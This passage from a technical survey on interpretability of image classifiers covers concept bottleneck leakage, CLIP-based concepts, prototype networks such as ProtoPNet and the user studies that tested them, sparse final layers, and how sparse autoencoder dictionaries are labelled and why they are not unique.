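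Suppose the concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4". If the model passed on only a correct yes or no for each, it could recognise every 3 as odd and every 4 as even. The other eight digits would get "no" for both concepts, and half of them are odd, so the model would have to guess. If all digits are equally common, it would be right on the 20% of images that show a 3 or a 4 and on half of the other 80%, for an accuracy of 60%. But the model passes on scores between 0 and 1. A 5 might get 0.04 for "is a 3" because of its shape, while a 0 gets 0.002. A person would read both as "no", but the second part can learn that 0.04 usually indicates an odd digit. A model can reach high accuracy this way even though its concepts contain almost no information about the task.

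Rounding the scores to yes or no would remove most of this information, along with the accuracy that came from it. Independent training is a milder remedy, because the second part learns only from true yes-or-no concept labels and so has little opportunity to learn to use extra information encoded in the decimals. On the birds, the independent model's error was about four percentage points higher than the joint model's. Leakage may explain some of this gap, though joint training can also improve accuracy in legitimate ways.

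The bird data allow another shortcut. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled "black wings". A network could recognise the species and then list its attributes without using the wings, and its concept accuracy could still be high because this shortcut also gives the right labels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used the same two datasets, found that the learned concepts did not correspond to the real-world ones.

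Researchers still disagree about how serious leakage is. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses information theory to measure it, while *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends it. One argument for leakage is that a list of concepts is rarely complete, and leakage can supply the missing information. This helps someone who wants accurate predictions, but not someone who relies on the concept names.

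### Concepts from a vision-language model

Koh and colleagues named a drawback of their models, which is that somebody had to label the concepts in every training picture. Newer models avoid this with CLIP, a pair of networks trained on many pictures and their captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a text, and matching pictures and texts get similar lists. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes the usual design. A user describes each concept in a few words instead of labeling it in thousands of pictures, CLIP scores how similar a picture is to each description, and a trainable classifier predicts the class from these scores.

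However, the scores are less reliable than human labels. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the term "concept hallucination" for cases where CLIP gives a high score to a concept that the picture doesn't show. A photograph of a fox whose tail is out of view might still score high for "tail", because foxes and tails go together in captions, and the explanation would then include the unseen tail. The paper tests for this with object parts in ImageNet, parts of birds, and elements of buildings such as arches and domes.

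*CHOQOLATE* notes that related concepts also tend to score high together. A lasso on the concept scores would therefore choose arbitrarily among "feathers", "wings" and "plumage", as it does among neighbouring pixels. To address this, *CHOQOLATE* merges similar concepts into groups and refers to the group in the explanation.

The meaning of a concept also depends on which vision-language model supplies it. *CI-CBM* (2026) replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar model, and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose in every setting, and the learned concepts matched their names better in most. With CLIP, one measure of this match, top-5 concept accuracy, had ranged from 49.4% to 74.9%. Another measure in the same test is computed with CLIP itself, so it can't reveal mistakes that CLIP makes consistently.

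*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways of making such models more faithful: reducing leakage and detecting concepts more reliably. Both are necessary, since a perfectly detected concept can still carry hidden information and a leak-proof score can still be wrong. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) applies CLIP to a classifier that already exists. It starts with CLIP's similarity scores and then adjusts them until the concepts can reproduce the classifier's internal activity, so the final scores depend more on that classifier than on CLIP. (Sparse autoencoders work in the opposite order, finding features first and leaving people to name them afterwards.)

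### Comparing parts with training pictures

Some evidence is easier to show than to name. A birdwatcher may recognise a sparrow because its head looks like another sparrow's, without a word for the pattern. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies birds in this way, using the same CUB photographs.

Convolutional layers first turn the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a list of at least 128 numbers. The network also stores ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, and each prototype is a list of the same length. For every prototype, the network finds the cell with the smallest squared distance d² and converts this distance into a similarity score:

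> similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of about 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7. A species' logit is a weighted sum of the similarities. In one example, a woodpecker's head had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype head of the red-bellied woodpecker, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a prototype wing. With weights of 1, these two parts contribute 10.891 to the logit.

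During training, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest cell from a training picture of the same species, so each prototype corresponds to a real patch that the network can display. They then refit the weights with a lasso penalty on the links between a species and the prototypes of other species. This pushes those links towards zero, so the network depends less on reasoning such as "it must be a sparrow because it has no woodpecker's head". Ten main terms per species remain, which is close to the five to nine items that people can handle and far fewer than the 199 pixels per digit in the MNIST model.

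With six convolutional networks, ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped pictures ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%. It was more accurate than the same network without prototypes in two cases, by up to 2.9 percentage points, and less accurate in the other four, by up to 3.5 points. Three ProtoPNets combined reached 84.8%, but this gives a reader three times as many prototypes to look at.

Rudin, who took part in this work, argues that these explanations are the model's actual computations rather than an account added afterwards. A saliency map only marks a bird's head, whereas ProtoPNet compares the head with a particular patch and adds the result to the logit. The argument holds for the final steps, but the lists of numbers that the network compares come from many convolutional layers, and the explanation doesn't show how those layers produced them. Each cell's numbers also depend on pixels outside the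 displayed patch, because convolutional filters wider than one cell mix in information from neighbouring cells.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of the field, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last step is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but it doesn't guarantee that people will find the prototypes meaningful.

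In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) object that two patches can be similar to the network but not to a person. They misled ProtoPNet with specially made noise and with the small distortions that ordinary JPEG compression leaves. The compression is more worrying because it can mislead the network without anyone intending it. If the training pictures of one species were compressed more strongly than the rest, a prototype that displays a beak could partly represent the compression.

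*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) had already offered a partial answer, a method for examining why the network treats a patch and a prototype as similar. It can show users that a match depends on something other than what they notice first. But the method runs separately after training, so ProtoPNet then needs a post-hoc explanation, which its design was supposed to make unnecessary.

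### What people made of the explanations

Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested whether such explanations help people judge a classifier. (Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, is a different researcher.) They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. They compared two methods based on heat maps, Grad-CAM and BagNet, with two based on prototypes, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the picture, and ProtoTree is a decision tree that checks for one prototype at each step.

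In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. The table shows the results for the bird photographs. The last column covers only pictures that the model classified correctly.

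| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. ProtoPNet best helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones, with a difference of about 20 percentage points between the first two columns, compared with 5 for Grad-CAM. In the distinction task, Grad-CAM did better than both prototype methods. But when the network was wrong, participants using Grad-CAM found the correct class only 26.4% of the time, no better than guessing. The study did not test the prototype methods this way.

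Kim and colleagues also compared the prototype models' similarity scores with participants' ratings of the same pairs. The correlation was 0.06 for ProtoTree, which is practically none, and there was no significant relationship for ProtoPNet. These results support Hoffmann and colleagues' objection using ordinary, unmanipulated pictures.

The study tested simplified explanations. A full ProtoPNet explanation has ten prototypes with their source pictures, heat maps, scores and weights, and the researchers removed most of these details after trial runs. ProtoTree has 511 decision points, which overwhelmed participants in the trials, so participants in the main study judged only the last two steps. They never saw the numbers that make the explanation exact, though that exactness is of little use to people if they can't cope with the complete version. The participants weren't bird experts, and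 Kim and colleagues acknowledge that experts in a real task might do better.

Participants still valued the explanations. On average, a model without them had to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before participants would prefer it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk task such as driving.

Researchers have since focused more on what people see in prototypes. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) lists scores for consistency, which measures whether a prototype matches the same part of the object across pictures, and stability, which measures whether it still matches that part when noise changes the picture slightly. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users split a prototype that responds to several different things, and tests this with 54 people on birds, cars and pets. In *ProDG* (2026), participants chose which of two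 explanations matched a picture and did significantly better than chance on ImageNet. However, one of the two explanations came from randomly selected classes, so the choice was probably easier than HIVE's, which used the four classes the model rated highest.

Prototypes may be more useful for finding faults than for judging single predictions. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) tests this with a ProtoPNet trained on bird photographs to which the researchers had added misleading patches. They deliberately chose a version that had overfitted to the patches. Of its 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly showed a patch instead of a bird, and participants had to find and remove them. This only requires noticing that a prototype doesn't show a bird, not accepting the network's measure of how similar two heads are. But people may have to look through all 1,509 prototypes.

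## Are coefficients readable when the features are learned?

A deep network ends in a linear classifier, so one can still use the lasso, with the network's learned features as inputs instead of pixels. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, did this with ResNet-50, a widely used image network whose last layer receives 2,048 features. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, that layer has about two million coefficients, far too many to read.

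### A sparse last layer

Wong and colleagues froze the network so that its features could not change, ran the training images through it and standardised the 2,048 features. They then replaced the last layer with a new one, fitted with an elastic-net penalty. Their solver starts with a penalty so strong that every coefficient is zero, then weakens it step by step to produce a series of models. For most tests, Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest model whose accuracy on held-out images was within 5% of the best.

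On ImageNet, about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate model. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the original (dense) layer and the chosen sparse one. In the last two rows, the layer could use only some of its features.

| Features used | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.03 | 72.24 |
| The ten with the largest coefficients | 58.46 | 69.78 |
| All the others | 55.22 | 10.84 |

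The ten largest coefficients of the sparse layer account for most of what it does. In the dense layer, the features outside the top ten do almost as well as the top ten, so many features must carry overlapping information. The sparse layer receives the same features, so a coefficient of zero is not evidence that a feature is uninformative, just as it wasn't for a pixel. The loss of accuracy can also be larger. On a set of ten kinds of scene, the sparse layer reduced accuracy from 83.3% to 77.4%.

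A reader still has to find out what each feature responds to. Wong and colleagues generated images that activate a feature as strongly as possible, and used LIME to mark the superpixels that activate it in a real photograph.

### Tests with people

To test whether people could predict the model's behaviour, the researchers showed them five of the features used for an unnamed class, each as an artificial picture with its coefficient. Participants then chose which of three photographs the model would give the highest probability for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, when guessing would score 33.3%. With the sparse layer, they were still right 57.3% of the time when the correct photograph showed an object of another class, so they weren't just recognising the class and looking for an example of it.

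The 63% comes from a different network than the one in the table above, a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. Wong and colleagues used it because artificial pictures from ordinary networks are often hard to make out. Its sparse version classified only 57.65% of the ImageNet test images correctly and used about 39 features per class. The sparse and dense layers drew on the same 2,048 features, so the difference doesn't show that the sparse layer's features were clearer in themselves. Five features are a larger share of 39 than of the many a dense layer uses, which probably explains part of the difference.

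Other tests looked for faults in an ordinary ResNet-50. Participants saw photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same feature and described what the photographs had in common. Their descriptions revealed that the model used a chain-link fence as evidence for "ballplayer" and water as evidence for "snorkel". When the researchers edited a fence or water into other photographs, the sparse model changed its answer accordingly. The original dense model did so only in some cases, so a fault found in the sparse model may also exist in the original but has to be checked there.

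More than 30% of the sparse model's errors on ImageNet disappeared when a single feature was set to zero. Participants judged that the top feature of the wrongly predicted class matched the misclassified photograph in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. A developer who finds that the model relies on red tips to recognise maracas, for example, can add training pictures of maracas without red tips.

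### Five features per class

Twenty features are still more than the five to nine items that people can hold in mind. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) limited each class to at most five features, which reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 62.2%. They then kept the sparse layer fixed and trained the rest of the network further, so that its features adapted to the few coefficients. This raised accuracy to 76.7%.

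Each class now uses five features, but different classes can use different ones, so understanding every class could mean studying up to 2,048 features. A second version picks every class's five features from a shared pool of 50. An extra term in the training loss encourages the features to respond to different places in the picture.

| Images | Original network | 5 features from 2,048 | 5 features from 50 |
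|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 86.6% | 86.5% | 84.0% |
| Aircraft (100 models) | 91.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.1% | 76.7% | 72.8% |

The size of the pool affects what the features can mean. With five features for each of 1,000 classes and a pool of 50, the average feature is used by 100 classes, so it has to respond to something that many classes share or to several unrelated things. In the larger pool, Norrenbrock and colleagues found many features that belonged to a single class. Such a feature may only detect its class, in which case saying that an image was classified as a crow because the crow feature was active doesn't explain the classification.

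Norrenbrock and colleagues compared each feature's average value in birds with and without a labelled attribute to find out what the features stood for. Some features matched a colour or a shape, such as a needle-like bill, and others matched no attribute. One feature in an aircraft model seemed to respond to planes with four engines. These matches are associations, so a feature that matches "needle-like bill" could be responding to something else that hummingbirds share. The researchers concede that matching every feature to a human concept remains difficult. Their evidence comes from labels, not from people trying to follow the explanations.

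### What learned features cure

Learned features improve on pixels most clearly in how they handle position. ResNet-50 computes how strongly each feature responds at each cell of a 7 by 7 grid and passes only the average to the last layer. If a striped flank activates one cell at 4.9 and the rest at 0, the average is 0.1 wherever the flank is, so the same coefficient applies to a zebra on the left and one on the right. Size still matters, because a larger flank that activates four cells at 4.9 would raise the average to 0.4.

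Examples can also illustrate a learned feature, though they hardly help explain a pixel. But learned features can replace one another just as pixels can, and the consequences may be worse. A hypothetical classifier decides between "zebra" and "not a zebra" from two features, "striped" and "hoofed", each either 0 or 1. In the training set, every zebra has both features, and the other pictures, of cars and plants, have neither. With an intercept of −2, the following three models make identical predictions on the training set and have the same lasso penalty. The last three columns show the probability of "zebra".

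| Coefficients (striped, hoofed) | Zebra | Tiger | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0, 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2, 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A lasso could select any of the three models. Someone reading the first model's coefficients would conclude that it recognises zebras by their stripes, and someone reading the second's would conclude that it uses their hooves. Both would be right about the model, but wrong to infer that the data favoured that feature. The choice between two neighbouring pixels rarely matters, but the choice between stripes and hooves determines whether the classifier mistakes tigers or horses for zebras. An elastic net would select the third model, which gives intermediate scores to both animals. Adding pictures of tigers and horses to the training data would break the tie between the models.

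A learned feature can also get weight as a suppressor, and having a name makes its coefficient easier to misread. In a zebra classifier, a "grass" feature might get a negative coefficient only because it corrects for a "striped" feature that also responds to tall grass. People might then wrongly infer that zebras avoid grass.

Scale also remains a problem because Wong and colleagues standardised the features. A small coefficient on a rarely active feature can have a large effect when that feature responds, as with rarely inked pixels.

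### Sparse autoencoders

So far, each feature has been a single unit of the network, also called a neuron. But a unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more properties than they have units, so they store each property as a direction, which is a particular combination of many units. If so, a list of these directions, called a dictionary, should give features that mix fewer unrelated things than the units do.

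A sparse autoencoder tries to learn such a dictionary. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe its two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

> z = ReLU(A(e − b) + c)
>
> reconstruction of e = Dz + b

Here e is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a picture or a patch of one, and z is the sparse code, usually a much longer list in which most entries should be zero. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one entry of z. Training adjusts A, D, b and c. In the simplest version, it minimises

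> squared difference between e and its reconstruction + λ × (sum of |z|)

This is the lasso penalty applied to the features' activity instead of their coefficients. The lasso selects one set of inputs for all pictures, while an autoencoder selects a few features for each picture. Another version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the layer produces (1.2, 1.6), the first two directions can reconstruct it with values of 1.2 and 1.6, at a penalty of 2.8λ. The third can reconstruct it alone with a value of 2, at a lower penalty of 2λ.

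If the layer feeds directly into the logits, each dictionary feature has a coefficient for each class. This coefficient is the sum of the products of the class's coefficients and the matching numbers in the feature's direction. If the class's coefficients for the two units are 2 and 1, the third feature's coefficient is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The feature's value is also 2, so it contributes 4 to the logit, the same as the two units together (2 × 1.2 + 1 × 1.6). In practice the reconstruction isn't exact, so the explanation leaves out the part of the logit that depends on the remainder.

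### Are dictionary features easier to recognise?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared dictionary features with single units in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments and analysed the answers of 392. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all with units or all with dictionary features. In each trial, the right of the screen showed nine pictures that strongly activated the unit or feature, and the left showed nine that barely did. The participant had to decide which of two further pictures belonged with those on the right, so guessing would score 50%.

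Participants could sometimes answer correctly from the subject of the pictures alone, without noticing what the feature responded to. For example, if the right side showed fish and the left side dogs, they could pick the fish. In the second and third experiments, the researchers therefore chose left-side pictures from the same classes as the right-side ones, or from related classes, where possible.

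| Experiment | Dictionary features | Single units |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ResNet-50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| 2. ResNet-50, similar subjects on both sides | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| 3. VGG16 (an older network), similar subjects on both sides | 81.5% | 77.1% |

All three differences are statistically significant. The dictionary features also affected the networks' logits at least as much as the units did, so irrelevance to the decision doesn't explain why they were clearer.

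Colin and colleagues report that the advantage of dictionary features grows in deeper layers, but the evidence is weaker. Accuracy rose significantly with depth for dictionary features (a correlation of 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG16) but not for units (0.09 and 0.24). Finding one correlation significant and the other not doesn't establish that the two differ. With about 80 features of each kind per network, the difference between 0.38 and 0.24 could easily be chance.

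The researchers built the dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorisation rather than sparse autoencoders. This method approximates the layer's activity by adding up directions that contain no negative numbers. They considered it more stable, and better suited to layers whose output is never negative. For each unit, they fitted a separate dictionary of ten directions to only the 300 pictures that activated the unit most, then tested the direction that was most often the strongest. This makes the pairwise comparison fair, but a dictionary of thousands of features for a whole layer might contain many that are harder to recognise.

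### What the studies of autoencoders found

Work on sparse autoencoders has produced mixed results. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied them to image encoders, models that combine images with text, and image generators, and reported interpretable features. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained one on the last stage of an aircraft classifier. Several features matched recognisable parts of aircraft, but others responded to more than one thing, and the features located parts only roughly. Sharma also suppressed selected features and measured the effect on the class logits, which tests whether the classifier relies on a feature more directly than looking at pictures that activate it.

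Chiaburu and colleagues are more critical. They trained three types of autoencoder on three image encoders and three sets of photographs, 27 combinations in all, and asked whether the usual measures of interpretability agree. One of these, the monosemanticity score, is based on how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. For a second measure, they adapted a test from language models:

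1. Cut each image into 16 patches and have a model describe every patch in words.
2. Give a language model the descriptions from five images that strongly activate the feature, along with the feature's value in each patch, and have it guess the concept.
3. Have it use this guess to predict the feature's values in ten other images, five of which activate the feature strongly.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual values.

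The table averages their results over the nine combinations for each type. Matching pursuit builds up the code one feature at a time.

| Type of autoencoder | Share of features active | Monosemanticity score | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest version | 50% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

Matching pursuit is the worst type of autoencoder by one measure and the best by the other. All 27 autoencoders explained between 89% and 99% of the variance in the layer's activity, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee readable features either. But half of the features were active in the simplest version, which is hardly sparse, and other settings might have given clearer features. The prediction score can also be low because the patch descriptions leave out what the feature responds to.

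Chiaburu and colleagues checked the prediction score against people, but with only 16 participants and two features, "branches" and "water". The language model's scores for individual pictures correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which they cite, avoids some of these difficulties by comparing the features with concepts that people have marked in photographs of birds and everyday scenes.

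### When the label is wrong

A coefficient on a learned feature is only as readable as the feature's label, and labels usually come from the pictures that activate the feature most. To measure how much of a unit's effect on the network occurs on those pictures, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on 50,000 ImageNet pictures.

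| Pictures that activate the unit most | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 10% (5,000) | 31% |
| Top 50% (25,000) | 77% |

One well-known method labels each unit using only the 15 pictures that activate it most strongly. For unit 136, these pictures show snow and skiing, but at lower values the unit responds to dogs and similar animals. Suppose a class has a coefficient of 0.5 for this unit, and a photograph of a dog on a carpet activates it at 2. The unit then adds 1 to the class's logit, and an explanation based on the usual label would attribute that increase to snow.

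Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as one that begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To test these descriptions, they had a vision-language model predict the unit's values in new pictures from the description alone. In ResNet-50, the average correlation with the real values was 0.38, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for three earlier methods. They also replaced the real values in the network with the predicted ones. On a scale where the unit's average value scores 0 and its real values score 1, their descriptions scored 0.07 and the earlier ones about 0.02 at most, so even the better descriptions miss most of what a unit does.

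Their method chooses concepts with a penalty that is 99% lasso, then searches among those with the largest weights. Skis and sleds often appear in similar pictures, so the choice between them can be as arbitrary as the choice between neighbouring pixels. Labels also depend on the method that assigns them. In *LINE* (2026), three methods sometimes give the same unit different labels.

These measurements are for single units, and dictionary features may respond more consistently across their range. But people often label dictionary features, too, from the pictures that activate them most. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this works for features tied to a particular place in the picture but may fail for others.

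### More than one dictionary

Even with perfect labels, it would be unclear which features to label, because the penalty on |z| doesn't determine a unique dictionary. Suppose one dictionary represents stripes with a single feature, which has a value of 2 in some picture. A second dictionary could have two features with the same direction and values of 1.2 and 0.8. The reconstruction and the penalty would be the same, since 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. A third could have one feature for striped animals and another for striped fabric, with only one active in a given picture, again with a value of 2. TopK discourages the second dictionary, which uses two of the k places for stripes, but not the third, which uses only one.

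The penalty can even be lower for a less useful dictionary. Suppose "striped" and "hoofed" have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both have a value of 1 in every picture of a zebra. Their total penalty is 2λ. A single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) and a value of 1.41 reconstructs the same activity with a penalty of only 1.41λ. (Directions must have a length of 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by stretching them and shrinking the values.) If the zebra logit has a coefficient of 2 for each of the two original features, the combined feature has a coefficient of 2.83 and contributes the same total of 4 to the logit. But the explanation has changed from "striped and hoofed" to, in effect, "zebra".

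The number of features found, or the absence of a particular feature, is therefore weak evidence about the network. If no feature for hooves turns up, the network may still represent hooves as part of a combined feature or split across several features. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several recent papers that found sparse autoencoder features to be unstable.

A dictionary of learned features doesn't have to be unique to be useful. One can describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue or by its hue, saturation and brightness. Both descriptions are accurate, and each is convenient for some purposes. Likewise, a developer who finds that a fence feature contributes to the class "ballplayer" can fix the training data, even if another dictionary would split that feature in two.

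One can test whether this defence holds for a given dictionary. A label should predict the feature's values in new pictures, including those that activate it only weakly. Suppressing the feature, or editing the corresponding object out of the picture, should change the logits as the label and coefficient imply. The dictionary should also do better in these tests than single units and than a dictionary fitted to a network with random weights.

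Retraining the autoencoder from several random starts would show which findings depend on the dictionary. One dictionary might have a single fence feature, while another has separate features for wire and posts. If the developer finds the same fault with both, the difference doesn't matter. If only one reveals the fence, the developer can still confirm the fault by editing pictures, but finding no fault with a single dictionary doesn't show that the classifier has none.
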